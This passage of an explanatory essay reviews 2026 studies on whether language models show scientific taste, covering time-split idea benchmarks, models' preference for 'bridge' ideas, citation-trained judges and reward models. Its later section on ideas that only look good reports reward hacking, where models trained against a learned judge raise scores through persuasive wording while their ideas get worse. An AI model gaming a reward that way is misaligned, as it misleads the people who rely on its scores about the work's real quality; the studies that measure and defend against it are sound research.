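Old text is also scarce. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens in 2024, nearly 60 times as many as talkie had. A 1901 cutoff would leave even less, and much of the physics of the time was in German and French. If a model failed, nobody could tell whether the cause was a lack of creativity or too little training data. Testing the effect of RLVR would be even harder, because modern training problems would expose the model to modern ideas. The talkie team avoided this problem in its chat version by training on questions and answers extracted from pre-1931 reference works.

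One way to avoid both leakage and scarcity is to use simulated worlds. In July 2026 Sendhil Mullainathan of MIT and colleagues trained a model on many simulated planetary systems that all obeyed Newton's laws, hoping that it would work out the law of gravity. Instead, it came up with a different flawed law for each system. The model learned only from orbits and could not read or argue as a reasoning model can, so the result is weak evidence about whether a reasoning model would do better.

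Even a clean relativity test would be hard to interpret, because a model that failed would have done no worse than nearly all of the thousands of physicists who had access to the same journals in 1901.

### How IdeaTaste works

Testing models on many ordinary ideas is easier than testing them on one great one. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared language models' proposals with the papers that four research communities later published. These communities work on machine learning systems (making models cheaper to train and run), code generation, world models (which learn to predict how an environment will change) and automated research.

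For each field, the team collected 30,000 to 95,000 papers published up to the end of 2025, and 1,136 to 5,188 papers from January to August 2026. An agent received a definition of the field and could take up to 20 steps to search the older papers, read their abstracts and draft a proposal. It could cite only papers it had found. The team ran six models in four ways, giving the agent only the definition of the field, or adding a topic, a map of popular tasks and methods, or a topic plus the proposals of earlier agents. The agents wrote more than 90,000 proposals in total.

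Citation matching measures whether agents draw on the same literature as people. Suppose a field published two papers in 2026, one citing works 1 to 4 and the other citing works 5 to 8, and two agents each wrote a proposal citing works 1 to 3. Each proposal shares three of four works with the first paper, so it scores 0.75. The first paper's closest match among the proposals also scores 0.75, but the second paper's scores 0, so the papers average 0.375. The final score is the harmonic mean of the two averages, 0.5. The harmonic mean leans towards the lower number, so agents that all imitate one part of a field can't score very well.

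Citation diversity measures how much the agents read and how little they repeat each other's citations. In the example, people cite four works per paper and the agents cite three, so the reading score is 0.75. The agents' six citations cover three different works, so the spread score is 0.5. Citation diversity is the product of the two scores, 0.375.

To compare ideas, a language model reduces each abstract to five parts: the type of contribution, the problem, the motivation, the approach and the research plan. For each 2026 paper, an LLM judge checks whether any of the five most similar proposals matches it on each part. Matches count for more on parts that papers rarely share. In machine learning systems, 28% of the 2026 papers shared a problem with another 2026 paper but only 4% shared an approach, so a match on approach counts about two and a half times as much as a match on problem.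 Idea diversity compares the proposals with each other in the same way, and is high when they share few parts.

The team scored the 2026 papers against each other in the same way to get a human baseline. On average, the agents reached about 26% of that baseline on citation matching and 18% on idea matching. No group of agents reached half the baseline on either measure.

Some of that gap comes from volume and access to information, not taste. Each paper had thousands of others to match, while most groups of agents wrote only 300 proposals. When two of the models wrote as many proposals as the field had papers, up to 17 times more, matching rose a little and then levelled off far below the human level. People also had more recent information, since someone who published in August could have read papers from January.

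Leakage probably did not help the models much. Four of the six were released in 2026 and may have been trained on some of the papers. The other two, Llama 4 Scout and Claude Haiku 4.5, could not have been trained on them and reached about 26% of the human level on ideas, compared with 14% for the four newer models.

None of the six models was among the strongest of 2026. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek-V4-Flash are the fast, inexpensive members of their families, Qwen3.8-27B is small, and Llama 4 Scout dates from April 2025. Only K2 Horizon, an open model with 375 billion parameters, is large. Stronger models might do better, but better models did not always match more ideas. Llama matched the most, even though reviewers gave its proposals the lowest ratings. Vague proposals may be easier to match.

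### Familiar problems, different approaches

If RLVR made models good at answering and bad at asking, one would expect the agents to miss the problems that people chose but, on a shared problem, to arrive at similar approaches. The agents did the reverse. They matched human papers far more often on problems and motivations than on approaches and plans. These are the shares of human papers in machine learning systems that had a match on each part, in percentages, for agents with an assigned topic:

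| Compared with the 2026 papers | Problem | Motivation | Approach | Plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other 2026 papers | 28.3 | 42.6 | 4.0 | 7.2 |
| Llama 4 Scout's proposals | 10.0 | 20.3 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash's proposals | 1.8 | 3.0 | 0.1 | 0.04 |

Zhong and colleagues conclude that the main bottleneck is more in deciding how to do the work than in finding what to work on. One example involves models made of many specialist sub-networks, called experts, only a few of which are used at a time. On a machine with little memory, fetching the missing experts is slow. In a human-written paper, researchers retrained the part of the model that chooses the experts so that it favours recently used ones. One of Qwen's proposals was to leave the model unchanged and predict which experts a prompt would need, so that they could be fetched early. Another of Qwen's proposals matched the human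 approach.

The table is weaker evidence for this conclusion than it looks, because people also agree with each other much more on problems than on approaches. Llama reached 35% of the human level on problems and 22% on approaches in this field, but 25% on problems and 39% on approaches in code generation. DeepSeek did fall further behind on approaches, but it found only about 6% as many of the problems as people did, so it is hard to call finding problems a strength.

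The "problems" in this comparison are also mostly gaps that a field already recognises, such as slow memory or a model that forgets, so an agent can pick them up from the literature without discovering anything. When the agents had to choose problems themselves, they chose from a narrow range. In automated research, the 2026 papers covered 200 different tasks, while the same number of proposals by DeepSeek covered 36 when the agents got only the definition of the field. The proposals covered 192 tasks when the agents got topics and could see earlier proposals. But the topics came from the labels on published papers, so people had supplied much of the variety.

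Assigning topics also made the ideas more varied. In machine learning systems, K2 Horizon's idea diversity rose from 49% to 83% with topics, and to 85%, about the same as the human figure, when agents could also see earlier proposals. The 1,000 personalities had a similar effect on the agents in the Picbreeder replica. But the extra variety hardly brought the proposals closer to the research people went on to do.

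### The blind review and the conformity objection

Matching does not directly measure quality, so the team also asked 11 experienced reviewers to rate 96 proposals and 96 of the 2026 papers without telling them which was which. Each document got two reviews. On scales from 0 to 100, the proposals scored slightly lower than the papers on presentation (58 against 62) and much lower on expected success (50 against 71). Reviewers typically chose the category for a 30–50% chance of working when rating a proposal and 50–70% when rating a paper.

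The gap in expected success probably arose partly because the reviewers saw titles and abstracts, and a published abstract usually reports that the method worked. The review was meant to be blind, but reviewers labelled 86% of the proposals as AI-generated, compared with 39% of the papers, so any prejudice against AI could have lowered the proposals' scores.

The obvious objection to IdeaTaste is that matching rewards conformity. A truly original question would match nothing. Even if a model had proposed special relativity at the end of 1904, it would have matched one paper among the thousands of 1905, and that match would have counted no more than any other. Zhong and colleagues accept that their measure describes what a community chose and does not establish what it should have chosen. They reply that if the unmatched proposals were overlooked opportunities, reviewers should have liked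 them, and the reviewers liked them least. These are the average scores:

| | Matched papers | Matched proposals | Unmatched papers | Unmatched proposals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected success | 69.0 | 54.2 | 72.4 | 46.6 |
| Feasibility | 74.5 | 66.2 | 76.3 | 61.5 |
| Contribution | 53.5 | 45.5 | 54.5 | 45.1 |
| Overall | 50.0 | 39.2 | 49.0 | 37.9 |

The reply is partly convincing. Reviewers did not mark down people's unmatched papers for being unusual, so they weren't penalizing everything unfamiliar. But the unmatched proposals scored clearly worse only on whether they would work, and their scores for contribution and overall quality were within about a point of the matched proposals' scores.

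Bold ideas usually look unlikely to work, and the unmatched papers had the advantage that someone had already made them work. The sample of 48 unmatched proposals is also so small that it would almost certainly not include a brilliant idea that turns up once in a thousand. The review does show fairly well that the typical unmatched proposal from these models was not an excellent idea that researchers had overlooked.

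### Models that keep building bridges

Another way to avoid the conformity objection is to compare kinds of ideas instead of individual ones. In *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026) started with 11,683 published papers, some from the leading machine learning conferences and the rest from *Nature Communications*, a natural sciences journal. For each paper, a language model extracted the central idea and identified four to eight earlier works that had probably inspired it. Nine models then received the titles and abstracts of those works and wrote a motivation and a method for a new idea.

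GPT-5.4-mini labeled every idea with one of seven kinds of opportunity, such as a contradiction, a missing explanation or a lack of evidence, and one of seven kinds of method. Its labels agreed closely with those of two of the researchers on 150 papers. The biggest difference between the human and model ideas was in the share of "bridge" ideas, which start from the observation that two lines of work have developed separately and ought to be connected. These made up 12.1% of the human ideas and 47.1% to 64.2% of the models' ideas. Methods that mainly combine or unify existing approaches made up 5.1% of the human ideas and 22.5% to 38.7% of the models' ideas.

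Two of the models were examined more closely, and "integrate" was the main operation in 34% of their ideas, compared with 2% of the human ones. People were about ten times as likely as the models to propose replacing one part of a method with something else. This fits the example of the experts in IdeaTaste, where the human paper changed the model itself and one of the proposals added something around it.

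This was not a strict time-split test, because the papers date from 2023 to 2026 and the models may have seen many of them. That should have made the models' ideas more like the human ones, so leakage is unlikely to have caused the gap. The task itself may have caused some of it. Someone who is given six abstracts and asked for a new idea will naturally look for links between them, while the real authors also had failed experiments, colleagues and years of their own work. Rewording the prompt did not remove the preference, and neither did replacing the abstracts with summaries of the full papers.

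Chen and colleagues also tested two models with their reasoning mode on and off. Reasoning raised the share of bridge ideas from 49.7% to 71.1% for Qwen3-8B, and from 52.2% to 59.1% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Bao and colleagues had found the opposite pattern, with reasoning models giving more varied hypotheses than other models, but they compared different models and measured how much the hypotheses varied in meaning. Comparing each model with itself, as Chen and colleagues did, is a cleaner test of reasoning before answering, though it doesn't isolate the effect of the training that taught the models to reason.

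Proposals to connect two fields or methods can be good ideas. OpenAI's model refuted the unit distance conjecture by connecting two fields, but that connection came with a proof, and there is no comparable check for a proposal to unify two methods in biology. A researcher who proposes a connection half the time is probably doing it out of habit.

### Choosing between two next steps

*Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) gave models the easier task of choosing between two directions that people had already written down. The questions came from 19 machine learning papers from December 2025 to February 2026, after the models' stated training cut-offs. Each question described a project's goal and results, then offered one direction that its authors recommended for future work and one taken from a similar paper. One question was about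 an agent that searches biomedical papers. Its authors wanted to give it tools that scientists use, such as following citations, and the alternative was to let human experts approve or redirect its decisions.

Eight models saw each of the 80 pairs in both orders. A model guessing at random would pick the authors' direction both times for 25% of the pairs. The eight models picked it both times for 45.0% to 67.5% of the pairs, with Gemini 3 Pro the highest. They picked the other direction both times for 15.0% to 36.2%. For the rest, their answer changed with the order.

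In a pilot study, ten people answered 95 questions about 23 of the pairs, seeing each pair in only one order, and chose the authors' direction 61% of the time. Scored by answer rather than by pair, Gemini 3 Pro chose it 76% of the time, but on the full set of questions. A crude rule that picks the option worded more like the project description would have agreed with the authors on 64 of the 80 pairs, or 80%. Agreement with the authors is therefore a poor measure of good judgment, and Trehan and Chopra do not present it as one.

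For 24 of the pairs, at least four models consistently preferred the direction that the authors had not recommended. In the most common disagreement, the authors favored better infrastructure or data and the models chose a new method. The models also often preferred to test whether a result holds at a larger scale or in other settings. Most of these preferences remained when the researchers told the models to predict what the authors would choose.

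One of the pairs seems to come from Si and colleagues' experiment, in which training raised the average reward for research ideas but not the best one. They recommended improving the agent that carries out the ideas so that it could handle more complex ones. Claude Opus 4.5 chose to improve the training objective instead, arguing that more than 90% of ideas already ran and the real failure was that the best ideas had not improved. GPT-OSS 120B agreed with Si and colleagues because the complex ideas were the ones that crashed. The test records Claude's answer as a divergence, but both arguments are reasonable, and nobody will know which direction is better until someone tries both.

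## Training models to have scientific taste

Citations show roughly which research other scientists found worth building on, and they exist for millions of papers. Although there is no verifier for good ideas, a program can check whether a model picked the more cited of two old papers, so citations can serve as a training signal. Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, call training on such signals reinforcement learning from community feedback. They define scientific taste as the ability to judge and propose ideas with the potential for long-term impact, and train one model to judge and another to propose.

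### A judge that learns from citations

Tong and colleagues took 2.1 million arXiv papers posted by the end of 2024 and paired those on the same narrow subject from about the same time. They kept a pair only if one paper had at least eight more citations than the other and the gap was at least 30% of the larger count. This left 720,341 pairs, 83% of them in physics.

The judge reads the titles, abstracts and dates of both papers, reasons about them and picks one. It makes eight attempts at each pair, and each attempt earns 1 if it picks the more cited paper and 0 otherwise. This is ordinary RLVR with the citation record as the verifier. In one example, the judge compared a new reinforcement learning algorithm with a method for generating training data, both from July 2025. It correctly picked the algorithm, reasoning that optimisation methods stay useful while data pipelines change often.

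In the tests, the judge saw each pair in both orders, and a pair counted only if both answers were right, so random guessing would score 25%. These are the results for judges built on two open models, in percentages:

| Test | Qwen3-4B, before | Qwen3-4B, after | Qwen3-30B, before | Qwen3-30B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citations, papers up to 2024 | 58.1 | 77.3 | 69.7 | 82.7 |
| Citations, papers from 2025 | 64.7 | 80.9 | 71.7 | 83.1 |
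| Citations, biology preprints | 53.1 | 56.3 | 65.0 | 70.6 |
| Reviewers' scores at ICLR | 65.3 | 79.4 | 76.8 | 88.5 |
| Attention in news and social media | 70.5 | 82.6 | 78.1 | 86.3 |

Part of the gain may come only from answering more consistently. Before training, the smallest model the team tried scored 5.3% on the first test, far below chance, which suggests it usually chose a paper by its position. But the 30-billion-parameter model started much higher and still gained 13 points. It ended slightly ahead of GPT-5.4, which scored 81.6%.

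The result for later papers is the most convincing. The larger judge's score rose from 69.6% to 81.4% on pairs from September to December 2025, after the release of both Qwen3 models, so memory of the papers cannot explain the improvement. Author fame cannot explain all of it either, because both judges still improved by at least eight points on pairs in which both papers involved the same computer science professor and came from the same quarter and subject.

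Taste carried over less well between fields. A 30-billion-parameter judge trained only on computer science papers improved from 64.4% to 70.9% on physics papers, while the judge trained on all fields reached 81.2%. Training on computer science alone therefore produced about two fifths of the improvement on physics that training on all fields did.

These tests avoid close calls, so they cover choices that researchers rarely need help with. In the first test, the more cited paper had at least twice as many citations as the other, and at least 32 more. For the ICLR test, the team took papers from the top and bottom tenth of each year's ratings, and the typical gap was six points on a ten-point scale.

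In *IdeaReward*, Xin, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested the citation judge on harder choices. They rewrote each paper as a proposal with a question, motivation, method and plan, which hides how the project turned out. In their scoring, guessing earns 50%. The judge scored 60.6% at predicting which of two papers on very similar topics gained citations faster, the best result among 23 existing evaluators. On pairs of accepted and rejected conference submissions, it scored only 51.6%. On 50 pairs of one human idea and one language-model idea, it agreed with experts 20% of the time. Most ready-made reward models did about as badly, which Xin and colleagues attribute to a bias towards machine-written text. When all the ideas are machine-written, a judge with that bias may reward the ones that sound most like a model.

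### Training a model to propose ideas the judge prefers

Tong and colleagues then used the smaller judge to train models that write ideas. One step works like this:

1. The model receives the title and abstract of a highly cited paper from 2025 and has to propose a follow-up, also as a title and abstract.
2. It writes eight different proposals.
3. The judge compares every proposal with every other, 28 comparisons in all, and each time names the one it expects to get more citations.
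4. Each proposal's reward is the share of its seven comparisons that it won. GRPO then makes the winners more likely.

The reward for proposal i is r(i) = wins(i) / 7, so a proposal that wins five comparisons earns 0.71. The group's average reward is always 0.5, and the eight proposals can't all tie because each would need 3.5 wins. Every group therefore changes the model, even if all eight ideas are bad, whereas GRPO with a verifier leaves the model unchanged when all eight answers are wrong.

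One of the paper's examples starts from an article on whether RLVR can take a model beyond what its base model can do. The trained model proposed a bonus for attempts that depart from the base model's usual paths but still look promising, an idea that resembles the method Hu and colleagues tested. The hard part is recognising which departures are promising, and for that the model's reasoning suggested "maybe a confidence threshold?".

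To evaluate the training, the team used 200 new papers from the same months as the training papers and 200 from later in 2025. For each paper, the trained model and its untrained version each wrote an idea, and GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Gemini 3 Pro voted on which idea would get more citations. The trained 30-billion-parameter model won 81.5% of the comparisons on the first set and 83.0% on the later one. The trained 4-billion-parameter model won 76.5% and 76.0%.

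An extra experiment in the same paper weakens the case that citations were responsible for the improvement. The team repeated the training with a judge that had never learned from citations, and the 30-billion-parameter model still won 73.0% and 70.5% of its contests. Two equal models would each win 50%, so between three fifths and three quarters of the improvement came from training with any language model as the judge, and the citation data added the rest.

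The trained model's ideas also competed with the three voters' own, winning 61% of contests against GPT-5.2, 58.5% against GLM-5 and 43% against Gemini 3 Pro. The untrained version won only 30% on average. But the voters answered the same question that the judge had answered during training, and no person rated the ideas. Although the voters predict citations for real papers with 84.4% accuracy, those papers describe finished work, and Si's earlier study found that ratings of untested ideas are unreliable.

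The method also leaves some of the problem finding to people, because the model starts from a paper that researchers have already made famous.

### Predicted impact and expert ratings as rewards

*MIRAI* (Li and Jacobson, 2026) predicts impact with a much simpler model. It turns a paper's title and abstract into an embedding and feeds this, along with the date, to a small neural network that trains in about five minutes. The network predicts the paper's citations after one to five years. A second version predicts its PageRank, a measure that gives more weight to citations from papers that are themselves central. For papers from early 2021, the rank correlation between predicted and actual five-year results was 0.62 for citations and 0.47 for PageRank. PageRank is arguably the better sign that a paper was a stepping stone, because it depends on what later researchers built on the papers that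 cited it. This also makes it harder to predict from text alone.

Li and Jacobson used the PageRank-trained version to select ideas, not to train the model that writes them. They gave Claude Haiku 4.5 an old influential paper and a new one that the network rated highly, and Claude wrote 32 proposals combining the two. The network then picked the best. In 300 trials, GPT-5.4 preferred these picks to proposals written with no selection by 48% to 36%, with the rest ties. But it preferred proposals from a version in which Claude chose both the new papers and the winning proposals to the network's picks by 62% to 22%. The network's picks scored higher than unselected proposals on significance and clarity, but no higher on novelty or technical soundness. Li and Jacobson point out that a language model may favor what another language model selected. They suggest tracking the ideas' citations over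 time.

Bao and colleagues used the ratings from their survey of scientists instead. They took pairs of hypotheses that the same scientist had rated and trained a Qwen3-14B model to give every hypothesis a score r. The training follows the Bradley–Terry formula, which turns two scores into a probability:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

For each pair, the training lowers −ln P, where P is the probability the model gives to the hypothesis the scientist preferred. Suppose A scores 2 and B scores 1, so the model gives A a 73% chance of being preferred. If the scientist preferred A, the penalty is 0.31. If the scientist preferred B, it is 1.31, and the training raises B's score and lowers A's. Bao and colleagues added a margin that grows with the gap between the scientist's two ratings. The formula uses only differences between scores, so a high score means a hypothesis beats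 others like it, not that it is good enough to pursue.

In biology, the reward model correctly predicted the scientists' preferences for 69% of pairs on novelty, 62% on feasibility and 67% on probability of being true. The best ready-made reward model was correct for 49%, 53% and 55%. Across the tests, the new model beat the strongest competitors by up to 27%, and by 14 percentage points on average. Language models that compared two hypotheses directly were correct for 53% to 61% of pairs, but their choices changed when the researchers reworded the question.

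The team also reports that its model exceeded the agreement between human reviewers, estimating from 26,731 conference submissions that independent reviewers agree on which of two papers is better 61% of the time. But the model predicted something different: one scientist's choice between two hypotheses about that scientist's own work. It could get better at this by learning the scientist's preferences, such as a dislike of expensive experiments, without getting better at judging experiments.

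A version trained only on novelty scored between 41% and 49% on feasibility, slightly worse than guessing, so rewarding novelty alone would probably push a model towards ideas that are harder to carry out. Bao and colleagues trained one model on all three ratings and lost no accuracy. Xin and colleagues also combined reviews, citations and artificial pairs in their reward model, which beat every competitor, scoring 72.4% on citations and 67.8% on reviews. It agreed with experts on 98% of the pairs of human and machine-written ideas. However, its training data included pairs of that kind, so it may partly have learned to recognise whether a human or a machine wrote an idea, although the team reports that simple shortcuts do not explain its results.

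### Fashion, delay and breaks with the past

All these judges are subject to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. A score that usefully ranks existing papers can become misleading when a model is rewarded for raising it.

Citations partly measure how crowded a topic is. A paper on a popular method gets more citations because more people are writing papers that could cite it. Matching papers by subject and date reduces but does not remove this effect, because one line of work within a subject can be far busier than another. A model that learns to propose research that will be cited may therefore favor the busiest lines of work, where other people are likely to have the same ideas anyway.

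Citations also accumulate slowly. Tong and colleagues define impact as all the citations a paper is ever expected to get, but they had at most two years of citations for papers from 2024 and seven to 19 months for the papers in their 2025 test. For recent papers, they therefore measured early citations. Waiting longer gives better labels, and Li and Jacobson found that five-year impact was easier to predict than one-year impact because early counts are noisy. But in their 2021 test, the only training papers with complete five-year records dated from 2013 to 2015. Their accuracy also fell for papers from 2020 to 2023, which they attribute to the rapid growth of computer science. A developer has to choose between recent labels that favor fashionable work and more reliable labels that reflect an older state of the field.

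A judge trained on past choices may also underrate ideas that break with them. The good results on papers from 2025 show that taste changed little in a year, but they provide almost no evidence about how the judge would rate work that changes what a field cares about. Such papers are so rare that a judge could misjudge every one of them and still score 83%. Bao and colleagues accept that their model captures current taste and will need recalibration, and they think reproducing how a community revises its standards is harder.

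Supporters can fairly answer that human reviewers are conservative too, and that a model could be very useful without ever overturning a field. But training against a conservative judge does more damage than a conservative reviewer does. A reviewer who dislikes a strange idea delays a paper that already exists, and another reviewer may like it. Training against a judge with the same dislike makes the model less likely to write anything similar again.

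One remedy is to train a separate judge for each researcher, which preserves the differences between their tastes. *TIGER* (Gu, Lin et al., 2026) did this for two PhD researchers, who each rated 2,000 ideas. The judge trained on a researcher's own ratings predicted that researcher's preferences best, getting 77% of pairs right for one and 80% for the other. Judges trained on language models' ratings got between 46% and 67%. The two researchers had fairly similar tastes, though, since each one's judge predicted the other's choices about 75% of the time.

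### Ideas that only look good

A judge that reads a proposal can respond to its wording as well as its content. Suppose the judge's score is the sum of the idea's quality and the proposal's polish, which vary equally and independently. A proposal that scores four points above average then has, on average, an idea only two points better in quality. If a model can improve its polish more easily than its ideas, training will mostly improve the polish.

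In *Style Wins, Substance Loses*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how much wording sways language models that judge ideas. They took 600 ideas from conference papers and had a model write 15 versions of each. Some versions kept the content but added grand visions, confident claims or an emphasis on novelty. Others removed the substance or introduced a logical flaw, and a few removed the substance and added persuasive wording. Human annotators checked 320 of the rewrites and found that 93% preserved the scientific content they were meant to.

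On average, four general-purpose judges scored a solid idea in plain words above a weak idea in persuasive language only 55% of the time. The rate varied widely by judge, and without background literature it was 94% for one small Qwen model and 1% for a small Llama model. The measure counts ties as failures, which lowers the rate for a judge that gives every idea the same score. When the team ranked all 600 ideas, changing the style replaced about 16% of the top 30.

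Warning the judges about style hardly helped. Ji and colleagues raised the 55% to 90% by adding a small model that identifies a text's style and instructs the judge not to reward it. However, the change in scores caused by style alone fell only slightly, from 0.57 to 0.50 points. They tested general judges and judges built for reviewing papers, but none trained on citations. Their rewrites also followed fixed procedures, whereas a model in training can find any wording that raises its score.

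*TIGER* contains the clearest evidence that a model's taste score can rise during training while its ideas get worse, along with a partial defence. Gu and colleagues trained small models to write ideas that match the taste of one person or one language model. Another model rewrites each idea in neutral words before a learned judge scores it for taste. To limit the problem, the reward subtracts penalties from this score for invented research gaps, unoriginality, impracticality, unimportance, incoherence, bad formatting and excessive length.

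The team removed these parts one at a time from a model trained to match the taste of GPT-5.6 Terra, and had Terra itself compare each version's ideas with the full version's. The version without the five penalties for poor content lost 69 of 76 comparisons, even though it had trained on a judge that imitated Terra's ratings. The version without the taste score lost 51, and the version without the neutral rewriting lost 45, a difference from the full version that could be due to chance.

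This defence has had little testing. The two PhD researchers preferred their own model's ideas to those of GPT-4.1, an older model, in 36 of 60 comparisons, which could be chance. Another language model sets the penalties, and its judgments of novelty may be wrong. Xin and colleagues gave four evaluators 50 ideas from published papers, and the share rated novel ranged from 42% to 100%, depending on the evaluator. The one that rated them all novel had found the original paper in 80% of cases.

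*Debate as Reward (2026)* describes a more cautious approach. The developers tried over 50 prompts and chose a judge that rarely approves a bad idea, even if it misses some good ones. This is a sensible defense against reward hacking, but the good ideas the judge misses are likely to include the unfamiliar ones, so this approach may worsen the bias against new ideas.

### Carrying the ideas out

A model trained for scientific taste should be tested on whether its ideas turn out well. People or machines would carry out a random sample of its ideas alongside a comparison set, with the same budget and without knowing where each idea came from. The comparison set should include ideas from the same model before training, from a version trained on an ordinary judge, and from experienced researchers who had time to develop them. The training would be a success if the model's ideas worked more often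 than the others and more often led other people to further results.

None of these papers reports such a test. Tong and colleagues leave carrying out some of the ideas to future work, and Gu and colleagues say that judging their ideas' impact would require doing the studies. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories (2026)*, which maps how research questions lead to one another, lists questions that Si's earlier study left open, including reward models that predict the outcome of carrying out an idea. Si's study is a good template, but its agent had no training in taste.

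*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures (2026)* comes close in another way. AI agents, again without taste training, proposed methods for correcting known kinds of misbehaviour in language models. The researchers also implemented ideas written by people and scored them with the same evaluation, training each one three times. Because the agents could revise their methods after seeing results and the people could not, the paper treats the outcome as evidence for dividing the work between agents and people, not as a direct contest.

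A convincing test would take a lot of work. If 20% of ordinary ideas succeed and 35% of the trained model's do, a study would need about 140 ideas in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Si's participants spent 103 hours per idea. At that rate, the study would take about 29,000 hours, or more than 14 years of full-time work for one person.

Machines can test ideas far more cheaply in areas where a computer can run the whole experiment. Si and colleagues built a system that tested its own ideas for training language models. Some of these ideas closely resembled papers released within the previous three months, although the models had not searched the literature. But where experiments are that cheap, a developer can reward the results directly and has less use for a learned judge. Taste is most valuable in fields such as medicine, where each attempt takes years,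 but testing whether a model has taste would take just as long in those fields.
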